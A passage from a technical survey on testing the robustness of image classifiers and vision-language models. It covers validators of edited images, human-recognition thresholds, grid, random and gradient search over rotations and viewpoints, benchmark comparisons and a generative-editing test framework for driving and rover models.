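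The reported agreement with people averaged 78%, but both validators missed most of the images that people had rejected. Across the three collections, both workers had rejected 95 images. SelfOracle, the more accurate validator, caught 29 of them, all from one program's SVHN images. It rejected 75 of that program's 76 SVHN images, including 46 that people could read. DAIV caught 40 of the 95 but also rejected 216 of the 819 valid images. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the six that people had rejected, and still scored 87%.

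Reconstruction error measures how closely an image resembles the training images, not whether it has kept its meaning. A person can still read a handwritten digit with faint grey noise behind it, but the validators often rejected such images because every MNIST digit has a black background. Validators of this type also cannot detect a changed label. For example, a 5 that has turned into a neat 1 still resembles the training images.

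### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check whether the meaning was kept by looking at both pictures and answering a question such as "Does the second picture still show a delivery van?" The 2026 studies discussed here tested such models on related tasks, not on edits made for robustness tests, so their figures are only a rough guide.

The most favourable result comes from *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark in which image generators solve visual puzzles by drawing the answer onto the picture. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, received the puzzle, a solution marked by a person and the generator's drawing, and checked whether the drawing matched the solution. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 269 of 280 drawings (96.1%). But a tester checking an edited street scene usually has no correct answer to give the judge.

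The choice of judge makes a large difference. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four vision-language models as judges on 2,400 labelled outputs of image generators. It measured each model's agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.81.

A poor judge can even rank the tested systems in the wrong order. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counted "mirages", which are answers that neither concern the image shown nor acknowledge that something is wrong with it. Human annotators found mirages in 39% of the unmodified model's answers, while a judge that could see the images found them in 45% and one that read only the text found them in 74%. The annotators rated the unmodified model the worst of the three compared, but each judge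 rated at least one of the two retrained versions as worse.

Percentage agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when most edits are good. If 5% of the edits change the input's meaning, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. A tester needs to measure both the share of bad edits that the judge catches and the share of good edits that it rejects, using edits like the ones in the test.

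### Thresholds from human recognition

One can measure how far a transformation can go before people stop recognizing the object, rather than judge each image, and require the model to recognize it up to the same point. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* for eight transformations, including frost, blur, contrast and brightness, with about 2,000 participants. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images from ImageNet, and five people judged every image.

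The strength of a transformation needs a common scale, because its parameter is a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to recognize, while the same offset can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore define the visual change between an image x and its altered copy x′ as

Δ_v(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established measure of image quality that equals 1 when the copy is as good as the original. The researchers set Δ_v to 0 if the copy looks better than the original, or if a second measure indicates that the change is invisible. They then sort the pairs by Δ_v and look for the point at which human accuracy falls significantly below its level on the originals.

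For frost, this point was 0.84, so a model must be at least as accurate on frosted images with Δ_v up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. A second requirement concerns whether the model's answers stay the same, which can be checked without correct labels. Its limit for frost was 0.91.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some gaps were small. ResNet50, a standard network, correctly classified 99.6% of the original ImageNet pictures and 99.1% of the frosted ones. On CIFAR-10, changing the contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. The classifiers are now old, but that doesn't affect the thresholds, which describe people.

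The thresholds depend on the images and the task. On the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the frost limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Telling a van from a bus is harder than spotting a car, so that task would presumably need a lower limit. The thresholds also depend on the number of participants. With fewer answers, a real drop in accuracy becomes significant only at a larger Δ_v, so the permitted range comes out too wide. Because the requirement compares averages, an individual picture can be illegible but inside the range, or clear but outside it.

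VIF also suits only some changes, such as noise, blur and contrast, and not a rotation or a newly painted snow scene. Like the whole-scene embedding in the previous section, it may hardly be affected by a distant pedestrian.

### When the judge and the model share their mistakes

An automatic judge is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested model. Riccio and Tonella's validators don't meet this condition, because they are designed to learn from the same images as the classifier. SelfOracle rejected almost all the SVHN images that were black-and-white outlines of digits, which look quite unlike the colour photographs in the training data, though people could read most of them. A classifier is likely to fail on such unfamiliar but legible images, so a filter that removes them makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

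The overlap is harder to trace with vision-language models. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, used GPT-5.2 to judge whether models had described a puzzle correctly. GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, which raised a concern about shared biases, so *VRIQ* repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. The two judges agreed on 97.4% of 1,045 descriptions.

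That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-5.2 agreed with the human annotators on only 92.8% of the descriptions. It disagreed with them on about 75, while the two judges disagreed with each other on about 27. Because each decision was yes or no, both judges must have given the opposite answer to the humans on at least 48 descriptions. Some of those human labels may be wrong, but adding a second judge from another company does not remove the need for a sample labelled by humans.

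Distances between embeddings have a related weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its embedding nearly matched that of the second. With an ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked like the first photograph, so a judge built on that network would rate two very different pictures as equivalent. With a network trained to resist small L2 changes, they could match the embedding only by changing the picture a great deal, and the result then resembled the second photograph. Unrelated ordinary photographs are unlikely to have such similar embeddings by accident. But a program that searches for test images the judge will accept exploits the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

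### Small changes that alter the class

These checks matter even for changes that most of the literature treats as harmless. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by reversing the usual attack. They looked for small changes to MNIST digits that make people see a different digit but don't change a robust model's answer. They chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which models withstood fairly large pixel changes.

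The first method changes only a small number of pixels. To turn an 8 into another digit, the program takes training digits of other classes and makes rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies. It picks the copy closest to the 8 and marks the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range. Many of these differences are irrelevant to the change of class, such as a slightly longer stroke at the bottom. So the program groups the marked pixels into clusters, applies every possible combination of clusters to the 8, and uses a generative model to choose the result that looks most like the new class. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

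The second method limits the L-infinity distance, so no pixel changes by more than 0.3, or 0.4 in a second version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, it blends the original towards an aligned digit of another class. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits. The change succeeded, by the 70% rule described earlier, for 55% of the examples with few changed pixels, 21% of the automatic examples at a limit of 0.3, and 37% at 0.4. It succeeded for 88% of the handmade examples at 0.4, which suggests that the automatic method misses many possible changes.

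The table shows how often six models agreed with people on the successful automatic examples. An asterisk marks a change of a type or size the model was not built to withstand.

| Model | Unmodified digits | Few changed pixels | L-infinity up to 0.3 | L-infinity up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against L-infinity changes up to 0.3 | 99% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
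| Trained against L2 changes up to 2 | 99% | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| L0 Sparse, built for few changed pixels | 99% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The column for 0.3 appears to be based on only 21 images, so small differences within it mean little, but the overall pattern is the same in all three columns. Networks trained against larger pixel changes also did worse than those trained against smaller ones.

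Another model was proven to classify 87% of MNIST images correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4 (its certified accuracy). On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labels people gave the changed images only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that alter a digit's true class.

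Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already described excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). In their version, the change to the picture can be any size, and the values in an intermediate layer of the network stay the same even though the picture's class has changed. They found this to be common in networks without robustness training. This is compatible with the table, in which robust models do worse, because the table concerns the final label under limited changes. A network can have more informative inner layers and still give too many images the same label.

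### Why the test set does not reveal the fault

It is puzzling that a model can ignore meaningful changes and still score 99% on unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical example. Each input has a class z, which is +1 or −1, and two features that matter here:

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

People judge by the sign of x₁, so x₁ carries the true meaning. The number k controls how closely x₂ follows the class. In the real world, k might be 100, and x₂ would then match the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who collect datasets remove unusual examples, which can make a meaningless feature look informative. In such a dataset, k might be 1.02, and x₂ would then match the class 99% of the time.

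A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is right on 99% of the dataset, ignoring labelling errors. An attacker has to move x₂ by 1 to change its answer, so it keeps this accuracy under any change of up to 0.99 per feature. But moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true class, and the classifier does not use x₁. For every input, some change within the 0.99 limit therefore makes the classifier disagree with people. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature like x₂ overly robust because it stays the same under changes that alter the meaning.

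They also give an example from MNIST. People can learn almost nothing about whether a digit is an 8 from the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum. In this tidy collection, however, that number predicts an 8 fairly well, even after pixel changes of 0.4. A test set collected in the same way is equally tidy, so a classifier scores better on it by using this feature. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust models agree with people more often, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

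### A ball that is too small and too large at once

Choosing the radius more carefully does not solve the problem. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true class. If an image equivalent to x is farther from x than ε*(x), every radius either excludes that image or includes one that should get a different answer, and a radius between the two distances does both.

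Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict on photographs once models became robust enough for it to show. Two later studies found class-changing images inside balls of the sizes that researchers use. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) searched for changes to ImageNet photographs with an L2 size of at most 30. People hardly noticed any difference in category when the changes were found with an ordinary network. With a network trained to resist changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also choose the new category in advance, and people picked it out of nine options about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The pictures appeared for 200 milliseconds, but viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

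Those images had 150,528 values, the same number as the van photograph. If their values also ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a typical photograph has pictures within a distance of 30 that most viewers assign to another category. The van photograph brightened by about 25 grey levels is farther than that from the original, at a distance of 38.8.

Even the standard limit on pixel changes is too large for some small photographs to keep their meaning. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-10 images altered by at most that limit, 8/255 per pixel value. Their best model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. From a small study with people, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, so human accuracy also levelled off near 90%. If all of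 these images were among the 26% that the model got wrong, nearly four in ten of its recorded errors came from images whose labels no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit their label, which makes checking this part of the benchmark.

### How many edits to check by hand

A tester with thousands of edited images can check a random sample. In the following calculations, an edit is invalid if it has lost its original meaning, whether it now shows something else or nothing recognizable. Suppose people inspect 300 edits and find no invalid ones. If the true invalid share is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

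(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If checkers find no invalid edits in a random sample of 300, the share of invalid edits is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If they find none in a sample of 100, the limit is about 3%, and if they find three in a sample of 300, it is about 2.6%. These limits assume that the checkers catch every invalid edit. If they miss one in five, finding none in a sample of 300 only limits the share to about 1.2%.

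The invalid share also limits what a failure rate can mean. Suppose a model fails 8% of 1,000 tests and 5% of the edits are invalid. That gives 80 failures, 50 invalid edits and 950 valid ones, but it does not tell us how the failures and the invalid edits overlap. If all 50 invalid edits are among the failures, 30 real failures remain:

30/950 ≈ 3.2%

If none of them are, all 80 failures are real:

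80/950 ≈ 8.4%

The true failure rate on valid edits can lie anywhere between these two figures. Riccio and Tonella's results suggest that it could well be near the lower one for tests that search for failures. Inspecting the 80 failures is enough to find the rate and takes little work. If 30 of them are invalid, the rate is 50/950, or about 5.3%. The other 20 invalid edits are then among the passes, and any that clearly show a different class are cases of excessive invariance. Better editing can also narrow the range. If at most 1% of the edits are invalid, the same 80 failures put the rate between about 7.1% and 8.1%.

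## Testing with rotations, lighting changes and new viewpoints

Once a tester knows which changes keep an image's meaning, they can apply them in bulk and count the errors. The van requirement covers 5,000 photographs, brightness offsets from −0.1 to 0.1 and tilts from −10° to 10°. There are infinitely many combinations, so the tester has to choose some. Steps of 0.02 in brightness and 2° in tilt give 11 values of each, which makes 121 versions of every photograph and 605,000 runs of the model.

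Two figures summarize the results:

average accuracy = share of all runs in which the label is correct

worst-case accuracy = share of photographs whose label is correct on every copy tested

The average is the right figure when a camera's tilt and exposure vary by chance and occasional errors are tolerable. The worst case matters if an attacker can choose the conditions, or if a single failure is serious and the system will process similar scenes thousands of times. The tester can also plot failures against tilt and brightness. A plot showing that the model fails on dark images tilted by more than 8° is more useful to an engineer than either percentage.

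A search can miss failures, so the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Grid, random and gradient search

Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values, as in the van example. Random search draws k random settings of the parameters for each image and counts the image as a failure if the model gets any of the k copies wrong. The resulting accuracy is called "worst-of-k" accuracy. Both methods need only the model's outputs.

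Gradient search also needs the model's internals. It uses the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Starting from random values of the transformation parameters, the program calculates how slightly increasing each one would change the loss, adjusts them to raise the loss, and repeats. The same method is the standard way to find adversarial perturbations of pixels.

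*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared the three methods on rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The grid combined 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, giving 775 copies of each image. The gradient search took 200 steps. The table shows the accuracy of standard networks, where lower figures mean the search found more failures.

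| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search found about as many failures as one random change, and on CIFAR-10 it found slightly fewer. A tester who relied on gradient search would have reported 63% worst-case accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose true worst-case accuracy was below 3%.

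Gradient search can miss the rotations and shifts that fool a model because it climbs the nearest peak in the loss and stops there. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the label. On MNIST, there were also large flat areas with no slope to follow. Pixel attacks rarely get stuck like this, presumably because they can move in thousands of directions, while a rotation and a shift together have only three parameters. Having so few parameters also makes a grid search practical.

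A network often fails on a photograph across several separate intervals of rotation angle, so checking only the two ends of a range is not enough. When *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) repeated some of its tests with 7,500 transformed copies per image instead of 775, accuracy was only slightly lower, so the grid of 775 does not seem to have been too coarse.

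Random search usually finds a failure when failures are common within the range. If the model fails on a share s of all settings for a given image, k random draws miss every failure with probability (1 − s)^k. Ten draws find a failure 89% of the time if s is 20%, but only 10% of the time if s is 1%. Reaching 95% when s is 1% takes about 300 draws. For most images in the study, only a small share of the grid caused errors, which explains why the full grid found so many more failures than ten random draws.

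The grid includes the unaltered image, so the network also classified the original version of any photograph that passed correctly. About 59% of the ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly without alteration had at least one combination of rotation and shift that made the network fail. Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from cutting off the corners of the picture. When they put each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%.

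As with colour shifts, training against small pixel changes gave no reliable protection. On the grid, a network trained this way was more accurate than a standard one on CIFAR-10 (6.0% against 2.8%) but much less accurate on MNIST (1.2% against 26.0%). Dunn and colleagues, who altered images with a generative model, found that such training made ImageNet classifiers less robust to changes affecting large parts of a picture.

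### Why the average does not give the worst case

Suppose a model fails on 5% of altered copies, and the tester makes 10 copies of each photograph. If the failures are independent, the chance that the model succeeds on all 10 copies of a photograph is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So although its average accuracy is 95%, the model fails on at least one copy of about 40% of the photographs.

Models with the same average error rate can have very different worst-case error rates, meaning the share of photographs with at least one failed copy. If a model is tested on ten copies of each photograph and fails on 5% of all copies, its worst-case error rate could be as low as 5%, if it fails on every copy of the affected photographs, or as high as 50%, if it never fails on more than one copy of the same photograph.

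Real failures are far from independent. In the ImageNet test, the network correctly classified 63.4% of randomly altered images. If failures were independent, it would have classified only about 1% of the photographs (0.634¹⁰) correctly under all ten random changes, but it did so for 47.8%.

One reason is that photographs differ in difficulty. The network got 24% of them wrong even without any alteration, and it presumably fails on most copies of those. A large van against an empty sky may leave such a wide score margin that no tilt in the range matters. If photograph i fails on each copy with its own probability q_i, the share of photographs that survive k copies is

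average of (1 − q_i)^k

which is never smaller than the figure calculated from the average failure rate, (1 − average q)^k. The more the photographs differ, the wider the gap. Copies of the same photograph also resemble each other, and a model that fails at 20° is likely to fail at 21°. Gaps in the training data add to the effect, since a model that has seen few tilted vehicles may fail on many tilts of many vehicles.

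So a tester has to measure the worst case directly and report the number of copies and the range, because the worst of 10 copies and the worst of 775 are different quantities. The correlation also affects the margin of error. The 605,000 runs in the van test come from only 5,000 photographs, so treating the runs as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is.

### New viewpoints and lighting in a renderer

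To show an object from a new viewpoint, a tester needs a renderer and a three-dimensional model of the object, because rotating a photograph of a van cannot show its other side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best, each from an ImageNet class found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They rendered each object at random positions and angles against a plain background and ran the images through Inception-v3, a standard classifier at the time.

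For the median object, the classifier was right on only 3.09% of the poses. This is weaker evidence against the classifier than it seems, because the poses included distant objects and views from any direction, and nobody checked what share of them people could recognize. Alcorn and colleagues themselves say that assigning an arbitrary pose to a class is an ill-posed task.

A second experiment started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a rotation of 8° to 10°, depending on the axis, or a sideways shift of 2 pixels. These results are more worrying, because turning an object by 10° rarely makes it much harder to recognize.

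Alcorn and colleagues also tested three levels of lighting. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between levels, so they conclude that the classifier is vulnerable to unusual poses in any light. But the small difference is only weak evidence of robustness to lighting, because an accuracy of about 3% could hardly fall further.

Their result on whether failures carry over from one model to another has a similar problem. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so it would have failed on almost any selection. The figure for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is lower, at 75.5%, but more informative.

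Gradient search did better here than on rotated photographs. Alcorn and colleagues looked for poses that produced a particular wrong label. All their searches began from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps. In the median case, random search found the intended label in 78% of trials and gradient search in 92%. They estimated the gradient by rendering the object twice for each of the nine pose parameters, once with a slightly higher value and once with a slightly lower one. Each step therefore took 18 renderings, so gradient search probably used many more renderings than random search.

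A differentiable renderer avoids these extra renderings because it can calculate how every pixel changes with every scene parameter. The chain rule of calculus then links the scene parameters θ to the loss:

slope of the loss in θ = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ × slope of the loss in the image

Here R is the renderer, and ∂R/∂θ is the table of all the pixel changes. Alcorn and colleagues found the slopes from their differentiable renderer surprisingly noisy, and the search found the intended label in only 32% of trials. This renderer also produced lower-quality pictures, so the comparison is not exact.

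Jain and colleagues had more success with a newer renderer and VGG-16. The model classified 98.6% of ordinary renderings correctly, but three versions of gradient search lowered its accuracy to between 48.5% and 65.7%. Random rotations of up to 43° lowered it to 58.2%, and those of up to 17° lowered it to 83.0%. The range of rotation therefore affected accuracy more than the choice of gradient method.

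Halton sampling, which spreads test points evenly over the range, produced the lowest accuracy, 27.4%, with rotations of up to 43°. It needed about five times as many attempts as gradient search to find each useful failure. Gradient search therefore saves computing time when rendering is slow, but relying on it alone is risky. A tester can start it from many points and compare the results with random draws over the same range. If the random draws find more failures, the gradient search has overestimated the model's robustness.

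### Maps of robust regions

With only two parameters, a tester can map a network's output over their whole range. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) moved a virtual camera around 100 objects from ten classes, changing its horizontal and vertical angles in 3° steps. They tested four networks on about 4,000 pictures of each object. The maps show the probability each network assigned to the correct class from each direction.

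Some maps contained "semantic traps", small areas where the network fails inside a region where it is otherwise confident and correct. The traps were especially sharp for InceptionV3. A test at a few well-spaced angles could easily miss such traps.

To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem started from a few viewpoints and grew a box around each one while the network's score stayed high. They divided the average size of the boxes by the size of the whole range and called the result the semantic robustness volume ratio.

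| Network | Correct on ImageNet photographs | Average robust region, share of all viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 8.87% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 9.72% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 16.79% |
| InceptionV3 | 77.5% | 7.92% |

InceptionV3 was the most accurate of the four networks but had the smallest robust regions, less than half the size of ResNet50's. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to robustness against new viewpoints. The size of the gap is less certain, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept only objects that a ResNet recognized well enough on average, which may have favoured ResNet50. Their method also checks the score only at the corners of each box, so the network can still fail at some viewpoints inside it.

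Averaging the maps of several networks revealed directions from which all of them failed to recognize a cup. Because the networks had different designs, their shared failures probably come from the training data, which may contain few cups photographed from those angles.

### Fixed benchmarks

Building such tests takes work, and laboratories that build their own cannot easily compare results. Fixed benchmarks avoid both problems by giving everyone the same images. ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and brightness changes, to the ImageNet test photographs at five strengths. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in their homes from prescribed angles and against varied backgrounds.

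ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of each original image, so a tester can calculate worst-case accuracy as well as the average, although the usual score is an average. Most images in ImageNet-R and ObjectNet have no second version showing the same object differently, so a tester usually cannot compare a model's outputs for two versions of the same object. These two benchmarks measure accuracy under unusual conditions, and a low score does not show whether the viewpoint, the background or the object itself caused the errors.

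Testers also can't use a fixed set to search for a particular model's weak points, because every model gets the same images. And since the images are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

### Vision-language models and rotated images

The classifiers in these studies are now old, and vision-language models have taken over many of their tasks. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could name the angle of photographs rotated 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° anticlockwise. The table gives the share of correct answers on 50 photographs when the models were not told to reason step by step.

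| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

With 50 photographs, each figure could be off by up to 14 points, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. But all three models score far below people on sideways images. Their scores at 90° and 270° are close to what a model would get by detecting that the picture was on its side and guessing the direction.

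This is a test of equivariance, because the correct answer changes with the image. A model could fail it and still describe every scene correctly. In one follow-up experiment that reveals more about consistency, Niu and colleagues made additional rotated copies of each image, asked GPT-4o for the angle of each copy, subtracted the rotation they had added, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy on images at 270° from 21% to 86%, which could not have happened if the model's answers had been consistent across copies.

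*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many vision-language models recognize the content of an image both upright and upside down. But given only the upright image, the same models often failed to predict what it would show if rotated 180 degrees. When the image contained text, their accuracy on this task fell almost to zero, even for models that read text well.

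Some failures are much cruder. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports how Gemma-3, an open model from Google, described a rotated photograph of a herder with horses. At 180°, it described a man hanging upside down over water with ducks, and at 270°, a grieving man beside a sheep pen. This was among its worst failures, so the example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

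None of these three studies tests changes in lighting or moves the camera around the scene, so they don't show whether current models share the older classifiers' weakness on new viewpoints.

### The same content as text and as an image

A vision-language model can receive a question as typed text or as a picture of that text. The two have the same meaning, which is easier to verify than it is for an edited photograph. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tested 15 models this way in *Same Content, Different Answers* (December 2025). Their first benchmark, REST, presents each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Their second, REST+, compares the text with ten images of it that vary in font, resolution and colour. A model's score is the share of questions on which its answer stayed the same, counting only questions whose text it could copy out without errors.

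| Model | REST | REST+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 11.3% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because REST combines four sets of questions and REST+ uses only one of them, the multiple-choice test MMLU. Still, the figures for GPT-5-mini show that a model can have similar average accuracy on text and images while answering many individual questions inconsistently. On the MMLU questions in REST, it answered 89.3% correctly as text and 87.8% as images. On REST+, of the questions it answered correctly in at least one version, it got 32.4% wrong in another.

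One possible explanation is that the models had seen the questions as text during training. To test this, van Sprang and colleagues wrote new problems with systems of equations, using only digits and five letters. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave consistent answers on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so on only 13.3%, although it copied out every problem correctly. It solved fewer than half of the problems in any form, and wrong answers to open questions can differ in many ways, so part of its inconsistency comes from a lack of ability.

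Leaving out text that the model misread isolates errors of reasoning, but it also makes some models look better than they are. At the lowest resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of the texts without error, though the researchers had checked that people could read them. Counting all questions lowered its REST+ score from 65.7% to 45.8%, but lowered GPT-5-mini's only from 67.6% to 64.8%. The lower scores are the relevant ones for a user who needs the same answer from a blurred scan as from a sharp one.

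The choice of font made little difference, but most models did better with coloured text than with black, even though colour doesn't change the meaning. Van Sprang and colleagues also found inconsistent answers about chess positions presented in two forms, and *XModBench* (2025) extends the comparison to sound. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists further reports of the same problem, including some on complex documents.

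Most of the models in the table are small or inexpensive, and newer models have since appeared, so the scores don't show what the best current systems can do. Anyone repeating the test should also submit each identical input several times, because some models' answers vary from run to run regardless of the question's form.

### Untested settings, combined changes and simulated scenes

A search can miss failures between its test points, but it usually misses more by leaving some parameters fixed. Hamdi and Ghanem calculate that testing 180 values for each of eight parameters would require 1.1 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take about 35,000 years at a million images per second. Their method of growing boxes needs 256 corners per step for eight parameters, which is feasible, but it explores only the area around its starting points. In practice, testers fix most parameters at a default value.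 Alcorn and colleagues, for example, varied the light's brightness but always used white light from directly above.

Testing each change separately also overestimates robustness. The ImageNet network in Engstrom and colleagues' study had a worst-case accuracy of 60.4% with shifts alone, 45.0% with rotations alone and 31.4% with both. Adding small adversarial perturbations lowered accuracy further, by roughly as much as the perturbations did alone.

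Results from a renderer also depend on how realistic its pictures are. Alcorn and colleagues checked theirs by rendering each object from 36 common viewpoints. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were not unusually hard in familiar poses. This is weaker evidence that a bus is rendered realistically from below, because the underside may be the least carefully modelled part. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of objects in unusual poses that the classifier misclassified, and reproduced those poses in the renderer. The photographs confirm that such failures happen outside the simulation, but they don't show how often.

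In Jain and colleagues' survey, 30 participants named the object correctly 98% of the time but rated the realism of the changes at only about 6.7 out of 10. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from the artificial look of the pictures. Tests with rendered pictures can also miss failures caused by glare, wet roads or a dirty lens if the renderer does not simulate them.

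## Testing with edited images against a written requirement

A generative image editor can make changes that no formula describes and few renderers include, such as turning the car ahead into a truck, filling the air with dust or changing the trees along a road. Most recent editors are diffusion models, which build a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) compared three kinds of generative model on five classification tasks, using 364 human evaluations. On the detailed photographs of ImageNet, diffusion models produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong than the older kinds did.

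In exchange, the tester gives up control, because a written instruction doesn't specify which pixels will change. SEFAR, a framework Mozumder and colleagues built around such an editor, shows what these tests can find and how hard the results are to interpret.

### From a driving rule to a list of suspects

The driving rule described earlier forbids accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. To test a model against it, the tester supplies the model, the rule, seed images on which the model already obeys the rule, and trees of features that should not matter. One tree starts at "vehicle in front" and branches into type (truck, bus, sedan) and colour (black, green, blue). Another starts at "background" and branches into natural and man-made things. Most branches also have an open slot for features that the expert did not think of.

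SEFAR then works in rounds:

1. It selects the broadest features, such as "vehicle in front".
2. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, changes the selected feature ten times in each seed image. ChatGPT writes the instruction from a template, along with a list of changes to avoid.
3. The tested model processes each edited image. If it breaks the rule, here by accelerating, SEFAR stores the original and the edited image as a pair.
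4. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, compares the two images in each stored pair and names what changed, first using the branches of the tree and then in its own words.
5. A language network turns these descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups the ones that lie close together, so that "blue" and "Dark Blue" count as one feature. The largest groups become the suspects.

The next round edits only the features suspected of causing failures. In the driving example, the search moved from the whole vehicle to its colour and type, and then to green, blue, truck and teal, the last of which was not in the expert's tree. The search can drop features that cause no failures, and it ends at the leaves of the trees or at a limit the user sets.

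The finer round matters because the clusters only show which changes are common among the failures. The "blue" group covered 69% of the image pairs, but if the editor often paints cars blue, blue will be common among the failures even if colour has no effect. In tests that deliberately painted the vehicle blue, the model broke the rule 11.3% of the time.

### Results on a simulated road, a campus and Mars

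Mozumder and colleagues tested three models. The first predicts steering and acceleration from images of a simulated town. The second detects traffic cones and pedestrians on a campus for an experimental NASA rover. The third detects big rocks in photographs taken by NASA's Mars rovers. They used 100 seed images per rule and made ten edited versions of each, which gave 1,000 tests per feature.

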